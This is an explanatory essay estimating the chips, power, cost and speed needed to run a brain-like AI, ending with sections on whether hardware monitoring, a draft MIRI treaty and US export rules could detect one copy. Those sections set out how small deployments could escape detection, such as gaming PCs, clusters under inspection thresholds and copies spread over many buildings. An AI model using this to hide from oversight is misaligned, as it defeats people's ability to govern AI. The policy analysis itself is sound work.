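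Needing only part of a chip saves money only if several copies can share the chip. A copy that needs a quarter of an H100 still takes up the whole chip if nothing else can use the rest, so running it costs $2.74 an hour instead of $0.69.

### When memory sets the number

The next table covers two amounts of stored weights. The first is Byrnes's upper limit of 100 GB, read 100 times a second. The second is 100 TB, which stores a separate strength for each of 10¹⁴ synapses and is read at Cannell's rate of 10¹⁴ bytes per second.

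| Requirement | RTX 5090s | H100s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 100 GB | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Read 100 GB 100 times a second | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Store 100 TB | 3,125 | 1,250 | 348 |
| Read 100 TB once a second | 56 | 30 | 6 |

Each chip provides arithmetic, storage and fetching, so the AI needs only as many chips as the most demanding of the three requires. With 100 GB of weights and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, arithmetic takes 2.5 H100s and fetching takes 3, so three chips are enough. They would rent for $8.22 an hour in total.

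A copy with 100 TB of weights would need 1,250 H100s just to hold them, which is enough chips for any compute estimate up to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even if the copy needed only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would draw 1.6 megawatts and cost $3,425 an hour. The same weights would fit in five Rubin racks, which would draw about 900 kilowatts including overhead. For an AI this large, the cost depends more on which memory estimate is right than on whether Carlsmith's or Byrnes's FLOP/s figure is right.

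### How much more power than a brain?

An AI that needs 10¹³ FLOP/s would use only part of an H100, and that part would draw less than twice the brain's 20 watts. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the AI would draw about 160 times as much power as the brain, and at 10¹⁷ about 16,000 times as much.

Newer chips bring power use closer to the brain's if lower precision is good enough. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, Rubin does 7 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second on 2,500 watts. A copy that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then use about 360 watts, or 18 times as much as a brain.

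Two people in an online discussion got very different answers from similar estimates of the brain's computation. One assumed that computers perform 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per joule, which is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ (5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per joule) = 200,000 watts

A reply cited the A100, the generation before the H100, which can do more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 250 watts. That is at least 4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about a thousand times the first efficiency figure. At that efficiency, hardware matching the same brain estimate would draw about 250 watts.

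The first efficiency figure came from a list of supercomputers. Such lists usually measure 64-bit arithmetic, and many of the machines use older or less specialized chips. The reply used the A100's best-case speed, which exceeds 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit integers, or with 8-bit integers and sparsity. The 250-watt figure covers only the chip.

The H100 calculation falls between these extremes, at about 3 × 10¹¹ useful FLOPs per joule. This seems a better guide to a whole data center's efficiency, because it uses dense 16-bit arithmetic and allows for idle time and overhead. But if the AI spends most of its time fetching scattered numbers, its efficiency could be closer to the supercomputer figure.

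If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule. This figure depends entirely on the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would be only slightly more efficient than the H100, and less efficient than Rubin at 8 bits.

### One or two watts for a language model

Language models can already use less power per user than a brain when many people share the same hardware. According to another online estimate, a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) uses about 1 to 2 watts per user at human speed. A model with 30 trillion weights might use 30 to 60 watts.

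The figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro support an estimate of about this size. Reading at a person's pace takes about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s:

1.1 × 10¹² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 1,300 watts ≈ 3.6 watts

The figure is so low because each user accounts for only a small fraction of the chips' power. Batching lets the chips read the weights once for many users. The chips can also process each user's text much faster than a person reads, so at human speed they have time to serve other users.

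A user who shared the chips with nobody would need far more. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights fill 35 H100s, which would draw up to about 45 kilowatts with overhead. The same chips could do enough arithmetic to serve more than 12,000 people reading at human speed, though serving them would also take extra memory for each person's text and additional computation for attention.

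A brain-like AI could reach such low figures only if its copies still shared most of their weights as they learned.

### What does an hour cost?

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 3,250 watts costs about 33 cents an hour, or 5 percent of the $6.85 rental price. Even at the 200-kilowatt estimate, electricity would cost only about $20 an hour.

Renting 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs slightly less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A company that pays a skilled professional $100 an hour could instead rent about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. An AI that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost $685 an hour, too much for most jobs unless it did something people could not.

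A copy could also work 168 hours a week, about four times a full-time employee's hours. The extra hours matter only if there is useful work to do at night and on weekends, and they do not change the comparison of hourly costs.

Rental prices vary widely, so these comparisons are approximate. EconoTimes put the median advertised price of an H100 at $3.53 an hour in the same week, which would raise the cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to about $8.80 an hour. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed an H100 for as little as 16 cents an hour and an RTX 5090 for 14 cents. The cheapest offers are a poor guide to what a large customer would pay. In one week of November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* recorded a 71 percent fall in the cheapest listing for the A10, a data-center chip, while the cheapest listing for a version of the A100 nearly doubled.

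Newer chips aren't necessarily cheaper for the same work. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200, from the generation between the H100 and Rubin, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. SemiAnalysis's comparison implies that this generation peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, one B200 would therefore supply about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for roughly $9.50 an hour, more than the same computing power would cost on H100s.

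### AI Impacts' range at 2026 prices

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that computing power equivalent to a brain's would cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. All of this variation comes from estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied both ends of that range by the same price, about $7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour for each FLOP/s, which spread the purchase cost of the hardware over five years.

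Renting H100s costs $2.74 an hour for 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, or about $7 × 10⁻¹⁵ an hour for each FLOP/s, a tenth as much. At that price, running one brain-like AI would cost about 22 cents to $69 billion an hour. The upper end still applies only if the AI has to simulate much of the brain's chemistry.

A tenfold fall in 11 years is much slower than the tenfold fall every four years that AI Impacts described. But the two prices aren't directly comparable, because rent covers electricity, buildings, networking and the owner's profit, and the H100 calculation assumes that 60 percent of the chip's peak performance goes unused.

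The purchase price of a gaming card has followed the trend much more closely. At its launch price and peak 16-bit speed, the RTX 5090 costs about $10⁻¹¹ per FLOP/s, some 300 times less than the $3 × 10⁻⁹ that AI Impacts gave for 2015. This is close to the drop expected from the trend over ten years. Some of the improvement comes from lower precision, since the card is only about 160 times cheaper per FLOP/s than the 2015 figure when it uses 32-bit arithmetic.

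Spreading the RTX 5090's price over five years, as AI Impacts did, gives a cost of about 0.7 cents to $2.2 billion an hour for one copy. This excludes electricity and the rest of the computer, and assumes the card always runs at its peak rate. Buying may be cheaper than renting for a copy that fits on one card, but a copy spread across hundreds of cards needs fast connections between them, which gaming cards lack.

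### How many minds could the supply of chips support?

Forecasts of how many AI systems the world will be able to run offer another check on the number of chips per copy. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) makes two such forecasts for the research organization Rethink Priorities. One starts with how many people and companies might want digital minds. For the other, Shiller projects the total capacity of AI chips, guesses what share might go to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals.

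Together, the two approaches suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller expects demand to limit their number more than computing power will.

If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one Rubin chip has enough arithmetic capacity for 1.6 copies with 16-bit numbers or 7 with 8-bit numbers. The 72,000 chips shipped per month at the December 2026 rate could run about 115,000 to 500,000 copies, if memory isn't the limit. Running 100 million copies around the clock would take 14 million to 63 million chips, or about 17 to 72 years of shipments at that rate.

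Shiller's projection is still possible if production grows quickly, or if the average digital mind needs far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Many of these systems would also run for only part of the day. Shiller assumes that a robot pet would be active for three hours a day, a robot nanny for 12, and a virtual employee for 24. Eight robot pets could therefore share the hardware for one continuously running mind if they were active at different times.

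A digital mind in Shiller's sense also doesn't have to be human-equivalent. Shiller scores systems on five traits, including stable goals, personality and the ability to learn. A robot pet with moderate intelligence scores 0.87 out of 1, while a highly intelligent virtual employee scores 0.36 because it might have little personality or few goals of its own. Hundreds of millions of robot pets could run on far fewer chips than the same number of virtual employees, so the forecast fits a wide range of estimates of the computing power one human-equivalent copy would need.

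## How much faster than a person could one copy run?

On 30 H100s, a copy with 100 GB of weights could probably think about ten times as fast as a person. Several hundred to a few thousand H100s might bring that to roughly 100 times. Beyond that, adding more hardly helps, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for messages from one another. Going much faster would take hardware that stores the weights right beside the circuits that use them.

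### Speed and throughput

Speed is how quickly one train of thought advances, while throughput is the total amount of thinking a machine does across all its copies. Ten copies at human speed do as many operations per second as one copy at ten times human speed, but the two setups suit different work. Ten copies can check ten separate designs in a day, but they may not be able to finish a ten-day proof in one day, because each step may depend on the one before.

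The same distinction applies to language models. A model can process all the words of a prompt at once, but it normally generates its answer one token at a time. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, now uses GPUs to process the prompt and its own chips to generate the answer. According to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), this yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

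### The simple rule

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, uses two emulated people to explain economist Robin Hanson's rule for how hardware needs change with speed. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. A brain-like AI running at k times human speed needs k times the FLOP/s and memory bandwidth it would need at human speed, but its stored weights stay the same.

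The table applies the rule to an AI that needs 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at human speed. It assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and that the AI reads its 100 GB of weights 100 times for each second of human-speed thought.

| Speed compared with a person | H100s for arithmetic, 10¹⁴ case | H100s for arithmetic, 10¹⁵ case | H100s to read the weights | H100s to store the weights |
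|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 30 | 2 |
| 100 | 25 | 250 | 300 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2 |

Under this rule, an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. At October 2026 prices, renting 3,000 H100s for an hour costs $8,220 and would buy 1,000 hours of thought at $8.22 each. The copy would complete a 2,000-hour working year in two hours.

### Thoughts have steps

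The rule assumes that a computer can always split work among more chips. But many neurons can't respond until others have, so some steps must happen in order, and each neuron takes milliseconds to respond. At about 100 steps per second, a half-second thought, such as recognizing a face and recalling the name, takes about 50 consecutive steps, or 100 if each step takes only five milliseconds.

Suppose the AI has to read all its weights once for each step. A Rubin chip can hold 100 GB and reads 19.2 TB per second:

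19.2 TB per second ÷ 100 GB = 192 passes per second

Eight Rubin chips can make 1,536 passes per second, ignoring the time they need to exchange results. A thought of 50 passes would take 0.26 seconds on one chip (1.9 times human speed) and 0.03 seconds on eight (15 times human speed). If the thought needs 100 passes, those speeds halve. With Byrnes's original estimate of 10 GB, a single chip could reach 19 times human speed on 50 passes. A program that uses only some of its weights at each step could also run faster.

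### Why more chips stop helping

To divide one step among several chips, programmers give each chip a share of the weights. Every chip calculates part of the result, and the chips then have to combine their parts before they can start the next step. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) puts the delay for one message between chips at about a microsecond, or a millionth of a second. If programmers divide the weights efficiently among N chips, each exchange involves about √N of them and takes 2 × (√N − 1) messages, one after another. With one exchange per step:

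time per step = bytes read ÷ (N × bandwidth per chip) + 2 microseconds × (√N − 1)

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading the model's weights from memory but lengthens the time the chips spend exchanging data, so past a certain number, more chips make the model slower. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, reaches a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100 chips.

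The next table applies this formula to an AI that takes 100 steps per second of human-speed thought and reads 100 GB at each step. One case has four exchanges per step, the number Erdil assumes for one layer of a language model.

| H100s | Speed under the simple rule | Speed with one exchange per step | Speed with four exchanges per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
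| 300 | 100 | 76 | 43 |
| 960 | 320 | 110 | 37 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 85 | 23 |

The formula is too pessimistic for the largest machines, because engineers can route messages through a branching network with fewer hops. Erdil's fuller model allows for this, and with one exchange per step it gives at best about 150 times human speed on 3,000 chips. The model also includes a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds for every exchange and about 4 microseconds to start each calculation. At 1,000 times human speed, a step that takes a brain 10 milliseconds has to finish in 10 microseconds. The two delays add up to about 11 microseconds, even before counting the time needed to read the weights.

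Faster memory gives a less than proportional increase in speed. Chips from the company Groq read memory at up to 80 TB per second, about 24 times as fast as an H100. Yet Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two or three times as fast as the fastest services on NVIDIA chips.

Speculative decoding can roughly halve the time a large model takes per token. A small, fast model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. A brain-like AI might use the same method when its next thoughts are easy to predict, but it would probably help least on hard problems, where speed may matter most.

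### When extra speed is nearly free

If the AI uses each weight about once a second at human speed, as Cannell's estimate implies, the 1,250 H100s needed to store 100 TB of weights would spend only about 2 percent of their time reading them. Even with delays from exchanging results between chips, they could run the copy at about 20 to 30 times human speed.

Running such a copy at human speed would waste most of the hardware, because another copy with different weights couldn't fit on the same chips. At 30 times human speed, the $3,425 hourly rent is about $114 per hour of thought. An AI with a very large memory might therefore run faster than a person because that is the cheapest way to use it.

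Slowing a mind down saves computing power but not memory, so below some speed, slowing it further saves hardly any money. Grace reports that Hanson, using estimates from 2015, put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. These figures make sense if memory is very cheap compared with computing. For 100 TB held in the fast memory of graphics chips, that threshold is well above human speed.

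### How fast are language models?

A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes 47 tokens per second in its standard service, according to Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*. A faster version on NVIDIA chips generates tokens up to eight times as fast (Harris 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*).

Cerebras's wafers have reached higher speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Smaller models run faster. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a small coding model, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports about 3,000 for gpt-oss-120B, which has 120 billion weights.

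| Model | Tokens per second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 14 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Up to about 376 | 113 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 225 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | 300 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 3,000 | 900 times |

A model that writes 225 times as fast as a person speaks does not necessarily think 225 times as fast, because it may write hidden reasoning before it replies. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token reply, the standard Astra service takes about seven minutes and a 750-token-per-second service takes 27 seconds. A person would need two minutes just to speak the reply.

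The wafers are fast because each has 44 GB of memory on the chip, so the weights don't have to come from separate memory chips, as Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*. A large model needs many wafers. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), which consists of AI-written summaries of a Cerebras article, gives 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a model with three trillion weights on 59 wafers. Each wafer holds part of the model and takes about two microseconds to pass its results to the next. The 58 transfers therefore add only about 116 microseconds to the 500 to 1,000 that each token takes in total.

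While one wafer works on a user's token, the others work on text from other users. If only one copy used the weights, most of the 59 wafers would be idle at any moment. The copy could still run fast, but its owner would have to pay for all 59 wafers.

### The price of fast service

Fast service costs more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens and twice that for Fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide. At those rates, an hour of continuous writing costs about $8.50 in the standard service and $42 in Fast mode. Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode also ran at about 2.5 times the standard speed (Edwards 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*), but Anthropic charged six times the standard price per token, according to OpenRouter's *Anthropic* listing.

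Under the simple rule, the price per token wouldn't rise. These prices include profit, and companies can charge more to customers in a hurry, but part of the premium reflects a real cost. To generate each user's tokens faster, a company has to serve fewer users at once, so each user pays a larger share of the cost of reading the weights.

Running a model faster can make each token much more expensive. In Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, eight H100s can serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed, 122 tokens per second, takes 48 H100s serving a single user. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $219 per million tokens.

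Most of this increase comes from no longer sharing the chips with 57 other users. A brain-like AI with its own weights wouldn't share its chips at either speed, so running it faster would raise its costs much less. It would still need six times as many chips to run at most twice as fast.

### Could a mind run a million times faster?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an emulated mind stays roughly proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. The brain does most of its work in parallel, so a machine can divide that work among many simple circuits. Hanson's term for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional is the "top cheap" speed.

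Hanson's chapter *Scales* estimates in two ways how much faster than a person one copy could run. Nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times as fast. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, it would run about a million times faster than a brain.

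The second estimate depends on switching speeds that whole chips don't reach. The V100's clock ticks about a billion times a second, so 10,000 ticks take 10 microseconds, and the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 2,000. Hanson acknowledges that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive. Running a chip faster generally takes a higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy.

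The distance signals must travel would also limit speed. At a million times human speed, a 10-millisecond step has to finish in 10 nanoseconds, during which a signal on a circuit board travels about 1.5 meters. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggests that special hardware made with 2024 technology could peak at about a million times human speed, though not cheaply. Someone who replied questioned whether such large chips could keep their clock rates, because signals need time to cross them.

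Existing hardware has run only small networks faster than real time. neuroAIx, which uses reconfigurable chips called FPGAs, ran a cortical circuit with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses at 20 times biological speed. A human brain has at least 300,000 times as many synapses. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, but it has only 512 neurons. Voltages in its circuits rise and fall as they do in neurons, but much faster, so the chip doesn't have to fetch each neuron's state from a separate memory to update it.

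These machines support Hanson's view that dedicated circuits can be very fast, but they don't show that cost stays proportional to speed at the size of a brain, where signals have to cross many chips. Hanson's rule seems reasonable for future hardware built for the purpose, but it would stop holding on graphics chips at around 100 times human speed.

### What a fast mind waits for

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the rest of a job. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast can write up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but Er reports that it finished work only 5.6 times as fast on GDP-Val, a test of professional tasks. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 percent of the standard service's time must have gone to something other than writing, such as running programs. Even if writing were instant, the work would then be finished less than nine times as fast as with the standard service.

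Experiments can take much longer than running a program. OpenAI describes researchers who start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It expects the faster model to let them run several rounds in a working day, but the model can only shorten the time spent planning experiments and interpreting results. To a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-hour experiment would seem to last about 14 months, and a ten-second wait for a colleague's answer would seem to last nearly three hours.

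Fast copies could avoid waiting for people by working with one another, but they would have to be close together. Hanson calculates that minds running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometers of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which such a mind would experience as a tenth of a second.

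Hanson expects managers and programmers to be among the faster minds, since one fast mind can coordinate many tasks without meetings. But fast programmers would still have to wait for their programs to run, so he expects them to favor software that can use many processors at once over software that must run one step at a time.

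## Could anyone monitoring hardware notice one copy?

If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, inspectors looking for large groups of chips or heavy power use would probably miss it. It would need two or three H100s, which fit in one computer and draw about as much power as an electric oven. A copy that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would fill a small data center, and even that might be hard to find.

### From a gaming PC to a data center

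The table uses 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent of peak speed.

| Installation | Useful FLOP/s | Power with overhead | Largest estimate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 8 × 10¹³ | Under 1 kilowatt | 10¹³, or 10¹⁴ with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Server with 8 H100s | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 kilowatts | 10¹⁵ |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 180 kilowatts | 10¹⁷ |
| Data center with 10,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 13 megawatts | 10¹⁸ |

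A gaming PC uses less power than many electric heaters, so it wouldn't stand out on an electricity meter. Such machines are also common. In early 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* put sales of the RTX 4090 at about 130,000, mostly to individuals. That figure covers only the card's first few months on sale and excludes all other models, so the number of capable cards in homes today must be much larger.

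US export rules have been more lenient toward consumer chips than toward data-center chips. The November 2023 rule introduced an exemption for chips meant for consumer use, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The rule also required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below the performance limit. These rules cover exports and don't limit how many cards someone in the United States can buy domestically.

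An eight-chip server draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, but few people could afford one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $250,000 for eight, and says that individuals rarely own as many as 16.

Exporting these chips to China requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to presume it would refuse applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200 and less advanced chips. To qualify, a chip must read memory at less than 6,500 GB per second and have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP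 is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 qualifies, with a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, while Rubin exceeds both limits. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licenses too.

A rack of Rubin chips draws 180 kilowatts and needs an industrial power connection and liquid cooling. It would stand out in a house but not in a commercial building, where that much power use is ordinary. Sales records are probably a better way to find a rack than its power draw, since NVIDIA makes all Rubin chips.

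Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A copy that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes 2,500 H100s and draws as much power as about 2,700 average American homes. A copy that stores 100 TB of weights takes 1,250 H100s. Detection is uncertain in both cases. A copy that needs 10²² FLOP/s would take 25 million H100s, which would be impossible to hide.

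These judgments are about finding buildings. A copy running on rented chips in a large commercial data center wouldn't change the building's appearance or power use much, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

### The 16-chip line in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their proposed treaty, which no country has adopted, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit.

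Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By the treaty's measures, it would take between 38 and 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit, depending on the precision used for the comparison. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight H100s, but they expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

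The next table shows how many copies would fit within each limit on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. It includes a US rule on remote access to chips, discussed below.

| Limit | H100s allowed | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Copies at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, if lowered | 8 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Draft treaty | 16 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| US remote-access rule | 757 | About 3,000 | About 300 | 0 |

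Memory requirements reduce some of these numbers. A copy with its own 100 GB of weights needs three H100s, so only five copies fit under the treaty's limit and about 250 under the US rule. A single copy with 100 TB of weights exceeds both limits.

The treaty limits each site and bans linking small sites together to get around the limit. The ban matters much more for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, than for running finished copies. Each copy can run on its own chips and work with the others by sending ordinary messages, as people do, so someone could spread 600 copies over 100 buildings without slowing any of them down.

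### When running counts as training

The draft treaty mostly restricts training. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOPs and could not exceed 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half peak speed.

A brain-like AI complicates this, because the treaty defines training as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by a learning method. A copy that keeps learning while it works seems to fit that definition. If all its computation counts, it would reach the limits after these lengths of time at human speed:

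| FLOP/s | Time to 10²² FLOPs (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOPs (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

On paper, the treaty would cover even a copy on a gaming PC after a few years, but nobody could enforce this without already knowing about the copy. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly a human upbringing, would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would need approval but stay below the threshold for the outright ban.

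Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if training keeps getting about three times more efficient each year, the cluster size inspectors must watch will shrink just as fast. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to about one RTX 5090 after four years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also say the treaty would not hold up if a different kind of AI needed far less computing power. This is a large part of why they want to restrict AI algorithm research as well as hardware.

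### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import certain chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says its new rule on remote access should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

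The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work as one system. It is equivalent to about 757 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each.

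A single rack of Rubin chips has about 10 million TPP at its 8-bit speed, which would be under the limit. Running at 40 percent of peak, it could do enough arithmetic for about 500 copies that each need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A copy that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would require H100s totaling more than three times the limit.

The rule therefore makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent the computing power for a large workforce of copies, but it wasn't meant to reveal a single copy and wouldn't do so. It depends on what exporters and data center operators know about their customers, and it doesn't apply to an American company or to someone in China with a gaming PC.

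### Would a one-card AI be ungovernable?

Byrnes argues that if one RTX 4090 is roughly enough to run a human-level AGI, AGI will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance. This would undermine some people's hope that regulation and monitoring will keep anyone from ever making a dangerous human-level AGI.

Byrnes also concludes that if a gaming card is enough to run AGI, it's already too late to invent AGI before the world fills up with chips that could run it. Some people think inventing AGI soon, before that happens, would be safer.

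In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also expects training to take very little hardware, and he predicts that tens of thousands of groups around the world will eventually be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where all the giant data centers are and what code they run would then help governments only slightly. His conclusion follows if his hardware estimate is right, but monitoring would be more feasible under most other estimates of the brain's computation.

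One objection is that a bigger computer will always run a stronger AI. If a gaming PC can match one person, a data center can do far more. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, 100,000 H100s could run about 400,000 copies. On this view, what matters is whether responsible organizations have more computing power than careless individuals.

Byrnes doubts that the owners of those machines would use them to protect everyone else. They might fail to coordinate, they might not try, or attack might be easier than defense. He points out that governments and research institutions, for all their power and talent, have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Whether an AI can create a pandemic depends on its own ability, not on how much smarter another AI is. He thinks one or a few AGIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably create one.

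This is a good reply for threats that are hard to defend against. It's weaker for others, such as cyberattacks, where the owner of a large data center could find and fix flaws before an attacker with a few copies exploits them. Scher and colleagues warn that even in those cases, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have secured every important system. The objection does show that monitoring large data centers would still be useful in a world of home AGIs, because those data centers would run the most capable systems.

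The other objection is that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that even the world's largest clusters can barely run them, and that by the time more efficient versions arrive, people will already have trustworthy AGIs to advise them.

Byrnes answers that researchers try far more ideas on small clusters than on huge ones. A startup or university group might find a much better algorithm and get it to human level on the computers it already has. He also thinks the prospect of AI advisers doesn't justify delaying planning.

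His own estimate leaves some room for this objection, because it is for a mature program. If the first version needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times his upper bound, it would take 250 H100s. That is well over the treaty's limit, so inspectors would have a chance to find it before anyone could run it at home. But Scher and colleagues are unsure that even 1,000 chips would be found. The warning could also be short. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, which a team of 30 could do in a year.

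### Capping ordinary computers

If data center monitoring can't catch a small AGI, another option is to make ordinary computers too weak to run one, as Cogliati (2025) suggests in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*. By his rough calculations, a computer with 64 KiB of total storage (about 65,000 bytes) definitely could not run an AGI capable of gaining independence, and one with 2 MiB (about two million bytes) very likely could not. Writing online as jrincayc, he says he would accept a worldwide limit of 512 KiB of working memory and 2 MiB of disk space.

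Byrnes's original estimate of 10 GB for a person's knowledge is about 5,000 times the 2 MiB limit, so by that estimate the limit leaves a wide safety margin. People could try to get around it by linking thousands of small computers, but Cogliati imagines connections no faster than an old telephone modem, which would make the combined system very slow.

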